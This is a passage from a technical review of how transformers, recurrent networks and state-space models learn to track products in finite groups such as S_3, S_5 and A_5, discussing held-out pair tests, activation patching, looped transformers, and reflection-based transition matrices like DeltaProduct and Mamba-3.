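A network might also memorise the effect of each pair of neighbouring inputs and build longer answers from these. Jeonghoon Lee designed a test for this in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*. Its main group is S_3 × S_3, whose 36 elements are pairs of elements of S_3, multiplied component by component. The generators a_0 and a_1 produce the first copy of S_3, and a_2 and a_3 produce the second. Training words are eight elements long and never contain a_0 and a_2 side by side. Every test word contains both a_0 a_2 and a_2 a_0.

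Lee's model gives each input a learned update, combines the updates with an order-sensitive rule, and chooses the group element nearest to the resulting state. It was right on all 250 test words at each of five lengths from 4,096 to 1,048,576, the longest being 131,072 times the training length. The comparison models were a GRU, a state-space model and a "bag" model that averages its inputs and ignores their order. All three stayed near the guessing rate of 1/36, or about 7 words in 250. Lee repeated the test with other held-out pairs and with S_5, whose generators were a 5-cycle r and a swap s. The table gives the number of correct words out of 250 at the longest length.

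| Group | Held-out pair, in both orders | Test length | Lee's model | GRU | State-space model | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 × S_3 | a_0 and a_2 | 1,048,576 | 250 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S_3 × S_3 | a_0 and a_1 | 1,048,576 | 250 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S_3 × S_3 | a_2 and a_3 | 1,048,576 | 250 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| S_5 | r and s | 65,536 | 250 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Lee argues that a model relying on stored pairs must fail because the test requires pairs that were absent from training. In the main test, however, a_0 and a_2 act on different copies of S_3, so they commute, and a model that tracks the two copies separately needs no rule for that pair. The second and third tests improve on this by holding out pairs that do not commute. But a training word can still contain a_0, a_2, a_1, which has the same product as a_0, a_1, a_2 because a_2 commutes with a_1. Training can therefore still include a_0 followed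 by a_1, separated only by an element that does not affect how they combine.

A model that has memorised the effect of each generator on each running product, a table of 36 × 4 = 144 entries, would also pass the test. If a_3 is a swap, a_0 and a_0 a_3 a_3 have the same running product, but the rule forbids a following a_2 only after the first. The model can therefore learn the effect of a_2 on that product from training sequences that contain a_0 a_3 a_3 a_2. Such a model should pass, since it composes.

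The comparison between models is weaker than the test. Only Lee's model received extra training signals, which taught it the effect of each generator and relations such as the number of times a generator must be repeated to give e. It was also given the group's elements for its final step, while the comparison models had to learn theirs. A model that learns each generator separately and has the rule for combining them built in does not need to learn anything about pairs, so holding pairs out does not make the task harder for it.

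Lee does not disclose the form of the hidden state, and the public code leaves out the model. When Lee softened the choice of the nearest element into a weighted mixture, accuracy fell from 100% to 4% at the first step of softening, and a measure of drift in the hidden states along the word rose from 0.03 to 0.83. Softening only the final choice could not change the earlier states, so the rounding to group elements seems to act on the updates too. If the rounding makes each update exact, a million steps are no harder than eight, because errors do not build up along the word.

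Lee's comparison models had little chance to learn. They received only 25 updates, from five epochs on 200 words in batches of 40. Chung and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 words at each stage for up to 500 epochs, and with that much training a tanh network tracked S_3 to length 1,000. Lee's comparison models were also near chance on a separate non-commutative task with six classes, so their failure may have had nothing to do with the held-out pairs. A fairer experiment would first train them until they mastered ordinary words in S_3 × S_3, then test whether removing the pairs made a difference.

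The S_5 result has a more basic problem, because its training words never show how r and s combine. With only r and s as inputs and both mixed pairs forbidden, a training word must be all r or all s. Only two of the 256 possible words of length 8 remain, with products r^8 = r^3 and s^8 = e. Both also fit the commutative group Z_10, so no network could learn S_5 from them alone. Lee's model must have got the rest of the group's structure from its extra signals and its construction. Lee presents the result as preliminary and acknowledges that the undisclosed construction may favour S_5.

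Holding out pairs could still be useful with well-trained networks and more generators. A transformer that uses the doubling method combines neighbouring inputs in its first layer, so it could fail to learn the product of a pair missing from training, even if its method is otherwise correct. A recurrent network that updates a running product would not have this problem. The test might therefore help distinguish a parallel method from a sequential one, but a failure would not by itself prove memorisation.

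The table lists the solutions each design can expose by itself. It omits the choice of labels, which affects what a network can learn but does not expose any particular solution.

| Design | Stored answers to whole words | Stored adjacent pairs | Counting without order | Tracking only a class of products | Method tied to training lengths or counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of equal size | no | no | yes | no | no |
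| Fresh random words, scored on the full product | yes, if there are too many to store | no | yes, in non-abelian groups | yes, accuracy stays at one over the class size | no |
| Longer words | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Shifted input frequencies | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Same elements in a different order | no | no | yes | only if both products are in the same class | no |
| Held-out adjacent pairs | no | yes | no | no | no |
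| Whole-group inputs instead of a few generators | yes, for long words | no | yes, if the counts work only for those generators | no | no |

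## What transformers learn in a single pass

In theory, seven layers are enough for a transformer to multiply 100 elements of any finite group in one pass. Liu and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether training finds suitable weights. They trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on each of their 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs labelled with the state after every input. For every automaton, including those for A_5 and S_5, there was a depth at which the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of positions right on new sequences.

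The table gives the percentage of correct positions for six of the groups.

| Group | Best run, 3 layers | Best run, 7 layers | Median run, 7 layers | Best run, 13 layers | Median run, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_2 | 99.9 | 100 | 84.8 | 100 | 90.4 |
| S_3 | 47.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A_4 | 49.1 | 90.9 | 60.0 | 99.7 | 88.2 |
| S_4 | 22.0 | 50.8 | 36.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| A_5 | 32.5 | 100 | 77.2 | 100 | 100 |
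| S_5 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

Solvability did not predict how many layers a network needed. Networks took seven layers for the non-solvable group A_5 but 13 for the solvable group S_4, which needs only three rounds of counting. Liu and colleagues warn against ranking groups by these figures, because labels from a larger group carry more information. The inputs also differed, with three different permutations in the words for A_5 and eight in those for S_4 and S_5. Still, the networks clearly did not find the shallowest solutions. Two rounds of counting solve S_3, but the best three-layer network got fewer than half of the positions right.

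Training was unreliable. The median accuracy of seven-layer networks was 85% on parity, the easiest task in the table, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on. Averaging the weights over recent updates helped. On sequences much longer than 100, training became too unstable and resource-intensive to continue. Scoring by position is also lenient, since with 99.3% of positions correct, as many as 70% of the S_5 words could contain a mistake.

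The results do not fit a strict doubling method either. Six layers of doubling would cover 64 elements and give about 65% on A_5, but the best six-layer network reached 98.8%. He and colleagues measured the reach of a single pass more directly, using words drawn from the whole of A_5 with a label at every position. Two-layer transformers were right for about the first 8 elements, four-layer ones for about 30 and eight-layer ones for about 110, and the reach of the two- and four-layer networks stayed the same on longer inputs. Doubling would give 4, 16 and 256, so the shallow networks must combine more than two stretches of the word in some layers, while the eight-layer networks extended their reach by a factor of only about 1.8 per layer. On A_4 × Z_5, which has a constant-depth solution, the networks ended at 25% on words of 128 elements, the score that counting alone would give.

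### How parity networks fail

Liu and colleagues tested parity networks that had been trained on strings of 40 random bits. They varied the share of ones in the test strings from 5% to 95%, and accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half.

Liu and colleagues propose that the network counts the ones and then reduces the count modulo 2, so it fails on counts that were rare in training. Accuracy did fall for counts far from the usual 20, and it fell more for low counts than for high ones, possibly because low counts usually occur near the start of a string in training but could occur at the end in the test. Shifting the positions at random during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this account.

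The networks also did badly on strings longer than 40 bits, partly because they had never received the later positions as inputs. Shifting the positions during training removes this problem, and it improved accuracy without fully restoring it. Leaving out position information had a similar effect. The counting explanation accounts for the rest, since about half of all random 80-bit strings contain 40 or more ones, a count that a 40-bit string reaches only if every bit is a one. Transformers that wrote out the state after each input, and were trained with a method that favoured recent tokens, had neither problem.

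### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a correct solution that needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps, such as the doubling method. In machine learning, the word usually means a pattern that gives right answers on the training data but wrong ones on other data.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" connects two meanings of "shortcut": a parallel solution that uses few layers, and a heuristic that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A half-learned version of the first can become the second. A recurrent network that tracks parity needs only the states 0 and 1, and both occur constantly in training. A transformer that computes parity by counting the 1s has an intermediate count that can take many values, and its accuracy depends on which of them training covered.

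How much unusual input frequencies harm a network depends on its parallel method. With doubling, every intermediate value is a group element. A_5 has only 60 elements, and random words soon produce them all at every stage, so unusual input frequencies should do little harm to a network that doubles, though it will still fail on words too long for it. The parity failures are therefore evidence of a weakness in networks that add up their inputs. They don't show what a network does with a group like S_5, where adding up is not enough. Liu and colleagues examined the internals of only a few simple models. On the line with walls, some attention heads gave equal weight to all earlier moves and others picked out the last visit to a wall, as in their two-layer construction.

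### Two methods for composing permutations

Li and colleagues studied which method transformers use for S_3 and S_5. For each group they generated a million different words of 100 elements, kept 10% for analysis, and trained language models to give the running product at every position. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. They considered four possible methods:

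- The sequential algorithm multiplies in one more element per layer, so 12 layers would reach only about 12 elements.
- The parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers, like the two rounds of counting for S_3.
- The associative algorithm is the doubling method.
- The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the whole running product, which a few early layers can do by counting the odd permutations. It then finds the rest of the answer, called the complement, by combining longer and longer stretches.

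The word (23), L, (12), R, (13), L from the earlier example shows the difference between the last two. Its product is (12). If we write each element of S_3 as (a, b), where b is the parity, the complement can be the number a. The table follows the last position and, for simplicity, assumes the parity is known from the first layer.

| After layer | Elements covered | Associative: product of these elements | Parity-associative: parity of the whole word | Parity-associative: complement of these elements |
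|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 6 | (12) | odd | 0 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | L | odd | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | (12) | odd | 0 |

Li and colleagues leave open how a network combines two complements, and the last row shows the difficulty. The product of elements 1 and 2 is (13), which has complement 1, and the product of elements 3 to 6 also has complement 1. Adding the complements would give 2, but the correct sum is 1 − 1 = 0. Elements 1 and 2 contain an odd number of swaps, which reverses the direction of the later rotation. The network therefore also needs the parity of the earlier elements alone.

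### Evidence from inside the networks

To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another. They changed the first element of a word, which always changes the product, and ran the network on the altered word. After a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden vectors at the first t positions with those from the original word, then measured how far the answer moved back towards the original product.

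In a network that runs the associative algorithm with exact doubling on a word of 100 elements, restoring the first 4 positions after layer 5 is enough to recover the original answer. After layer 6 it takes the first 36 positions, and after layer 7 all 100, because the information about the first element has moved that far along the word. With the sequential algorithm, this information would move one position per layer, while with the parallel algorithm it would jump to the last position in a fixed layer.

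Some trained networks matched the pattern for the associative algorithm and others matched the one for the parity-associative algorithm, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. In parity-associative networks, the result depended on whether the products of the original and altered words had the same parity. If they did, the pattern looked like doubling. If they did not, from about layers 3 to 5 onwards, restoring only part of the word moved the answer closer to the original product but left it with the wrong parity.

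Linear classifiers trained on the hidden vectors gave matching results. In both types of network, the longest word whose product a classifier could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative networks, a classifier could also read the parity from early layers, at every word length. In the S_3 networks of this type, the classifier for the product put a probability of about 1/3 on the right element from around the second layer, as expected when only the parity is known. In associative networks, a classifier could read the parity only in the last layer or not at all.

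The attention heads differed too. In one parity-associative S_3 network, a head in an early layer gave significantly more weight to odd permutations than to even ones at about 90% of the word lengths tested. No head in an associative S_3 network did so at more than 3% of lengths. In associative networks, attention formed a rough tree, with each layer linking positions further apart than the one before.

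Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. They also found none of the parallel algorithm, even on S_3, where it would have needed fewer layers. They caution that a network using an algorithm must match its pattern, but a match does not prove that the network uses the algorithm, since a messier method could produce the same pattern. But the patching, the classifiers and the attention measure different things, and the patching and the classifiers always put a network in the same group. Together, the three are good evidence that these networks combined neighbouring stretches of the word.

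### What decides which method a network learns

The two types differ early in training. Associative networks improve on parity and on the full product at the same time. Parity-associative networks first learn the parity for all 100 positions, then learn the product for longer and longer words. Li and colleagues could therefore classify later networks after 10,000 training steps.

Model size made little difference to which algorithm a network learned, but architecture and starting weights mattered a lot. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

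Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned. Networks first trained to output only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Other networks started from random weights and were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents made of S_3 elements. When each document favoured certain elements, these networks always learned the associative algorithm. Documents of uniformly random elements had no effect. It is unclear why the skewed documents helped, since they contained no information about multiplication.

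Networks using the associative algorithm usually learned faster and stayed accurate on longer words than those using the parity-associative algorithm. In both types, accuracy dropped steeply somewhere near the training length, though the parity-associative networks stayed accurate on parity at greater lengths than on the product. In a separate experiment, five networks with the GPT-2 architecture were trained on words of 10, then 25, 50 and finally 100 elements. All five were perfectly accurate on words of up to 25 elements. When the length rose from 25 to 50, only the networks using the associative algorithm generalised.

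### How much data a single pass needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked how many training words a transformer needs when the test words are no longer than the training words. They trained six-layer transformers from random weights, mainly on addition modulo m. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set, up to about 16 million words, with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. The table gives the results when every position had a label.

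| Modulus | All words of length 10 | All words of length 20 | Mixed lengths 2 to 10 | Mixed lengths 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 644 | 313 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3,700 | 8,300 | 66,800 |
| 20 | 21,900 | 85,300 | 190,900 | not learned |
| 50 | 1 million | not learned | not learned | not learned |

These groups are abelian, so in principle one layer is enough. The addition table modulo 20 has only 400 entries, yet the network needed 85,300 words of length 20, with 1.7 million labels, before it could add 20 numbers reliably. Without labels at the intermediate positions, the transformers failed on all but the smallest settings. Liu and colleagues had seen a milder effect on S_5, where their transformers lost accuracy as fewer positions had labels. Even when the labels gave only the object in first place instead of the whole permutation, the best 16-layer network reached 99.6%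 accuracy on words of 40 elements.

The mixed lengths are the more informative part of the table, because a network that reuses one rule should benefit from them. But modulo 3, the mixture of lengths up to 20 required 18 times as many words as length 20 alone. The ratio that Ebrahimi and colleagues use to measure reuse across lengths was about 1 or lower for transformers, and they conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. They found a similar pattern on S_5, and in transformers modelled on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

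These networks also failed on longer words. On words twice as long as the longest in training, no transformer scored above 0.04 in any modular addition setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A parallel algorithm or a fit to the training lengths

The studies of Li and of Ebrahimi seem to support opposite explanations of success in a single pass. One is that the network has found a real algorithm in parallel form, and the other is that it has fitted the lengths it saw in training. Differences in the networks and tasks could explain the disagreement. Most of Li's networks had twice as many layers as Ebrahimi's and had already learned from ordinary text, and they trained for 20 passes over 900,000 words. Modular addition also rewards counting, which depends on the range of counts seen in training, while S_5 does not reward counting.

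Li's networks broke down near 100 elements, although 12 layers of doubling could cover far more. They may still have learned to double, because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. The eighth layer would combine stretches of 128 elements, which no 100-element word requires, so a network can learn the first seven steps correctly without learning the eighth. Evidence for an algorithm therefore has to come from inside the network, as in the patching experiments, or from how the word length it can handle grows with depth, as in the measurements on A_5.

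Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, also matter. Doubling requires each layer to look back an exact distance, so a network that represents positions imprecisely may combine the wrong stretches. This may be why *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports worse results on A_5 without position encodings. The experiment trained on words of 12 elements, tested on words of 36, and kept rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Parity doesn't depend on order, so removing position encodings could help there, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

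Generalising to a larger group is different from generalising to longer words. In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained a transformer on words of 24 swaps that moved at most 10 of 25 objects, choosing the objects at random each time. The transformer then predicted the permutation with nearly 100% accuracy for words that could move all 25. They left open whether it had found a general algorithm.

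Their test is less demanding than training in one respect, because the network probably has to follow a shorter chain of moves for each object. If the test swaps are spread evenly over all pairs, each object moves about twice in a test word, compared with about four times in a training word, because the same number of swaps is shared among more objects. The result still shows that the rule for one swap carried over to new combinations of objects. In a variant with swaps of neighbouring objects only, a simple training scheme confined each word to one window of adjacent places, and the network did poorly on the larger group. Petschack and colleagues suspect that it learned the small group and where the window was. Splitting the window into several pieces that could overlap solved the problem.

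### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, so it cannot learn a separate rule for each depth. If the number of passes grows with the length of the word, the conjectured limit for fixed-depth networks no longer applies.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) tests this on a related task, in which a permutation links each node of a graph to the next and the network must predict which node it reaches after a given number of hops. This is equivalent to tracking one object as the same permutation is applied repeatedly. A looped network, which applied a block of four layers eight times, solved the task in every run. An ordinary transformer with the same total depth of 32 layers never solved it under the same training. It did succeed with a lower learning rate, or when its intermediate layers also received labels, so it had enough depth but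 was hard to train. The looped network handled successive hops in successive passes, which is the sequential method that Li and colleagues did not find in ordinary transformers.

Looped networks can also sometimes go beyond their training lengths. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a looped transformer learned to follow chains of relations in a knowledge graph (a collection of linked facts) from training examples of at most 12 steps. At 15 steps, the intermediate results were still fully readable from its hidden vectors. This is a modest extension, and the task does not involve groups.

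The evidence on S_5 itself is less encouraging. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) trained a looped transformer and two ordinary ones, with two and six layers, on 10,000 words of 1 to 40 elements. The looped network repeated its block up to once per element. None of the transformers got a whole word of 100 or more elements right, and the two ordinary ones failed on S_5 even within the training lengths. The training set was about a hundredth of the size that Li and colleagues used, so the failures may be due more to the lack of data than to a limit of looping. They do show that a network can have enough passes and shared weights and still not learn the general rule.

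Another way to reuse a computation is to pass its result to the next position. In a modified transformer called LIFT, the network's probabilities for the current product become an extra input at the next position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) compared LIFT with an ordinary transformer on S_5, using two-layer models and words of up to 16 elements. The ordinary transformer solved words of up to 6 elements and was at chance on words of 12 or more, even with eight times the training.

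Training such a network step by step is slow, so Tirosh and colleagues first computed the extra inputs with another network, the teacher, and then trained LIFT on all positions in parallel. With a recurrent teacher that had mastered the task, LIFT solved every training length and got 96% of words right at length 32 and 65% at length 64. A weaker teacher also helped. With an ordinary transformer that did no better than chance beyond length 8 as the teacher, LIFT solved words up to length 12 and half of those of length 16, but failed on longer ones.

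LIFT gains its reach by using more than one pass. When it runs on its own outputs, it must finish each position before starting the next, as a recurrent network does.

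## How recurrent and state-space models compare

Recurrent networks already have the feedback that LIFT adds to a transformer, since each position receives the state from the position before it. State-space models have this feedback too, but their update is linear in the state, and the groups whose running product they can track depend on the matrices they use. Researchers have tried many kinds of matrix since 2024.

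### One recurrent layer against many layers

Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a simple recurrent network, S4, Mamba and their own state-space model, IDS4 (input-dependent S4), on Z_60, A_4 × Z_5 and A_5. For each word length, they compared how many layers each network needed to pass 90% accuracy on whole words.

A single layer was enough for the recurrent network and for IDS4 on all three groups at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the words got longer, on A_4 × Z_5 as well as on A_5. The transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba at each length, and often more. Because the training words were as long as the test words, the comparison measures how much depth a given length requires, but doesn't test whether a network can handle words longer than those in training.

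For A_5, Merrill and colleagues could explain the growth in depth with a theorem. Written out for three inputs, the update of a state-space layer gives

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3,

and longer words give longer sums of the same form. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add up many numbers, so the whole layer is in TC0 if such circuits can also compute the matrix products. In S4 each product is a power of a single matrix, and in Mamba it splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, one for each diagonal entry. TC0 circuits can compute both if the numbers have O(log n) bits for words of length n. A fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers therefore cannot solve A_5 at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, even though the update looks sequential.

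The theorem does not explain the results on A_4 × Z_5, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues left open whether their networks could not represent a solution or could not learn one.

They also proved that a layer escapes the limit if it applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which turns it into a recurrent network, or if it makes the full transition matrix A_t depend on the input, as IDS4 does. If A_t is the permutation matrix of the input at step t, multiplying these matrices gives the permutation matrix of the inputs' product, so one layer can track any finite group.

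The changes differ in how much computation they need and how much of it can run in parallel. Updating h to A_1 h + b_1 and then to A_2 h + b_2 has the same effect as one update with the matrix A_2 A_1 and the vector A_2 b_1 + b_2. Hardware can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs and process a word of n elements in about log_2 n rounds. Two tanh updates do not merge into one tanh update, so a recurrent network normally has to take the elements one at a time. IDS4 keeps the parallel method but has to multiply full matrices. With the 110-dimensional state that Fujii and Yamakita used for IDS4, multiplying two matrices by the usual method takes 110³, or about 1.3 million, multiplications. Two diagonal matrices of that size take 110. Later designs are meant to need an amount of computation between these two.

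### What diagonal updates can track

With a diagonal matrix, each number in the state has its own update, h → λh + b, where λ and b depend on the input. If b is always zero, each number is only multiplied, so the order of the inputs makes no difference. If b can be nonzero, even a single number can depend on the order of two swaps. Suppose that (12) replaces h with −h and (23) replaces it with 2 − h. Starting from 0.3, the word (12), (23) gives −0.3 and then 2.3, while (23), (12) gives 1.7 and then −1.7.

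The state can grow when a word is repeated. The word (12), (23) has product L, and L³ = e, so after three repetitions, or six inputs, the state should again represent e. Instead it goes from 0.3 to −0.3, 2.3, −2.3, 4.3, −4.3 and 6.3, and after 600 inputs it reaches 600.3. A decoder could still find the product from the remainder after division by 6, but it would have to handle values that never occurred in training. With a fixed number of bits, the state eventually becomes too large for its fractional part to be stored.

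*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that no choice of λ and b avoids this. The proof allows complex numbers, so multiplying by λ can also rotate the state. If λ has size below 1, the update gradually erases the past. If λ has size above 1, or if λ = 1 and b is not zero, the state grows without limit. Neither kind of update is useful for tracking a group at fixed precision. The remaining updates are rotations. If two inputs rotate the state about different centres, some sequence of inputs produces a pure shift, like the step of 2 in the example, and repeating that sequence sends the state to infinity. The rotations must therefore all share a centre, which means they commute. So one diagonal layer can track a group at fixed precision exactly when the group is abelian.

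More layers help because the rotation in one layer can depend on the states of the layers below. A model with k layers can provably track a group if and only if the group has a subnormal series of length k with abelian factors. This is the chain of subgroups from the definition of a solvable group, with k steps from the identity to the whole group. Z_60 needs one layer, S_3 and A_4 × Z_5 need two, and S_4 needs three. These numbers match the counting rounds for each group. No number of diagonal layers can track A_5. Unlike the circuit argument, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, but it assumes fixed precision.

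For S_3, the two layers compute the signed count of rotations step by step. As before, the element (a, b) rotates left a times and then swaps b times. The first layer stores a sign, which starts at +1 and flips whenever b is 1. The second stores a complex number on the unit circle. Each input turns this number by a/3 of a full circle, forwards or backwards depending on the sign just before that input.

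Training from random weights did not find this solution. The experiments in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* used words of up to 60 elements for training and up to 1,000 for testing, with 81 runs per network and group. A network passed if its best run was more than 90% accurate at some length of at least 100. AUSSM, a diagonal model in which every λ has size 1, passed on all six abelian groups with one layer, up to lengths between 200 and 1,000. With two layers it could represent both S_3 and A_4, but it passed on neither. When training started close to the hand-built solution for S_3, the network learned the task and stayed accurate on words at least four times as long as those in training, so the solution is stable enough for training to keep it.

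### Negative eigenvalues

Mamba has a more basic limitation than AUSSM, because its diagonal entries are real numbers between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear update of fixed precision can solve parity at all lengths only if one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it leaves on the same line. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so Mamba's are all real and positive.

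The reason is easiest to see for one layer and a word of only ones, where the network applies the same matrix at every step. If no eigenvalue is negative or complex, the state eventually either settles or keeps growing in one direction, and at fixed precision the output stops changing. But the right answer alternates between odd and even with every additional 1. A single number can track this if each 1 multiplies it by −1.

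Grazzi and colleagues therefore replaced each of Mamba's diagonal entries s with 2s − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and requires no extra computation. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear model whose transition matrix is I − βkk^T, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. The input determines both k and β. At β = 1, this matrix deletes the part of the state that points along k, while the modified matrix, I − 2βkk^T, reverses that part and is therefore a reflection.

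The models were trained on parity with words of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on words of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original Mamba scored 0 and the original DeltaNet scored 0.02, while the modified versions of both scored 1.

Sign changes are not enough for most groups. A real diagonal matrix can make a state alternate between two values but not cycle through three, and Grazzi and colleagues proved that stacking such layers does not help. Reflections are more powerful because a swap of two objects is a reflection. If the state is a list of five numbers and k has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the first two places and zeros elsewhere, reflecting along k exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the other three unchanged. A single layer of the modified DeltaNet can therefore solve S_5 if every input is a swap or the identity e.

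The experiments on S_5 matched this prediction. Most settings used training words of 32 elements, and the results are the best of three runs for each network. When every input was a swap or the identity e, one layer of the modified DeltaNet learned the task completely, while five layers of the original extrapolated only slightly beyond the training length. Inputs that moved three objects made the task harder for every network, though five modified layers still extrapolated well. With inputs from the whole of S_5, no network got any whole words right at length 30. Splitting each permutation into four tokens helped the five-layer modified DeltaNet, which stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did badly in every setting, with or without negative entries.

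### Several reflections per input

Any permutation of five objects is a product of at most four swaps, which suggests giving the network four reflections for each input. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, used the matrix

A = (I − β_1 k_1 k_1^T)(I − β_2 k_2 k_2^T) ⋯ (I − β_n k_n k_n^T),

with each β between 0 and 2. The cost of an update grows in proportion to the number of reflections n.

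They trained one-layer networks on words of up to 128 elements from S_3, S_4, A_5 and S_5, and tested them on words of up to 512. The networks needed two reflections for S_3 and four for S_5, as the count of swaps predicts. They needed only two for S_4 and A_5, although the count predicts three for S_4 and four for A_5. S_4 has the same structure as the rotations of a cube, and A_5 has the same structure as the rotations of a dodecahedron, the solid that Zhang and Li also found in the hidden states of LSTMs and GRUs. Two reflections are enough to make any rotation in three dimensions, just as the swaps (12) and (23) make L. This reasoning does not apply to S_5, which is not a group of rotations in three dimensions.

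Siems and colleagues checked whether a network trained on S_4 used this geometry. In one part of the network, the β values were close to 2, the value for a perfect reflection, on all 24 permutations. Three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in that part's vectors k. When each β was limited to between 0 and 1, networks failed to learn the task even at the training lengths, however many reflections they used. Matrices with β in that range either leave the state unchanged or shrink part of it, so they cannot rotate it.

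Adding layers was a poor substitute for adding reflections. With one reflection per input, models with five layers failed on S_4 and S_5. On S_3, two layers did badly and three were needed in practice, although the same paper contains a proof that two are enough for the symmetry group of any regular polygon, a class of groups that includes S_3.

### Moving entries instead of mixing them

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar range of matrices in a different way. Its model, PD-SSM, uses the transition matrix A = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers and P has a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere. Every permutation matrix has the form of P. Two columns of P can also have their 1 in the same row, which merges two states, as happens when an input overwrites a memory cell.

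The product of two such matrices has the same form, so hardware can combine updates in parallel. For an N-dimensional state, each multiplication takes about N operations, as with diagonal matrices, instead of the N³ needed for full matrices. For A_5, treated as an automaton with 60 states, that is about 60 operations instead of 216,000. One layer can represent any automaton with N states, whereas the diagonal models need more layers for more complicated solvable groups and cannot represent non-solvable groups.

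Choosing a position for each 1 is a discrete choice, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Terzić and colleagues therefore use the hard choice to compute the network's output and a smooth version of it to compute the gradient. In tests by Chung and colleagues, one layer of PD-SSM trained on S_3 words of up to 60 elements stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100 but not at 200. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the entries of D always have a size below 1, which keeps the state from blowing up but also makes it fade.

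### Mamba-3 with a reflection

Mamba-3, published in 2026, adds complex-valued updates to Mamba. In the version that Fujii and Yamakita tested, the transition multiplies the whole state of each block component by a single number d_t, so the transitions always commute. They added a reflection term, which gives

h_t = (d_t I − β_t k_t k_t^T) h_{t−1} + input terms,

with β_t between 0 and 2. Two such transitions commute only if their vectors k are parallel or at right angles (or if one β is zero). The same holds for swaps. The vectors for (12) and (34) are at right angles, and the two swaps commute. The vectors for (12) and (23) are at an angle of 120 degrees, and the swaps do not commute.

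Fujii and Yamakita trained their models on words of up to 64 elements. For S_5, the words used only swaps of neighbouring objects. The table gives the percentage of final products that were correct, averaged over three runs. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with an added number that scales down the old state. The version in the table uses the wider range of β.

| Network | Z_5, length 64 | S_5, length 64 | S_5, length 128 |
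|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 99.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3, two blocks | 100 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100 | 52.9 | 2.3 |
| Mamba-3, one block with reflection | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| DeltaProduct, two reflections | 89.8 | 100 | 99.3 |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |
| IDS4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary Mamba-3 improved with depth at length 64, but at length 128 its accuracy was close to chance even with four blocks. A network with one reflection per input solved the task at both lengths, but every input is a swap, which requires only one reflection. The DeltaNet results of Grazzi and colleagues suggest that inputs drawn from all of S_5 would be much harder for such a network.

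DeltaProduct with two reflections and Gated DeltaNet did worse on Z_5 than on S_5, although the theory would suggest that Z_5, which is abelian, is easier. A step round a cycle of five is a rotation, which takes two reflections, while a swap takes one. The training also differed, with 20,000 updates for Z_5 and 60,000 for S_5. A group's place in the theory therefore does not reliably predict how hard it will be for a particular network.

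Even with the reflection, Mamba-3 became less accurate on longer words. Over five runs on S_5, mean accuracy fell to 83% at length 256, 55% at 512 and 3% at 2,048. At length 256, individual runs ranged from 24% to 100%. Much of the decline came from Mamba-3's rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors by an angle that accumulates along the word. This rotation makes the network depend on position, although a swap has the same effect wherever it occurs. Without the embeddings, every run was perfect up to length 512, and mean accuracy was 92% at length 1,024 and 67% at 2,048.

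### Why linear updates drift

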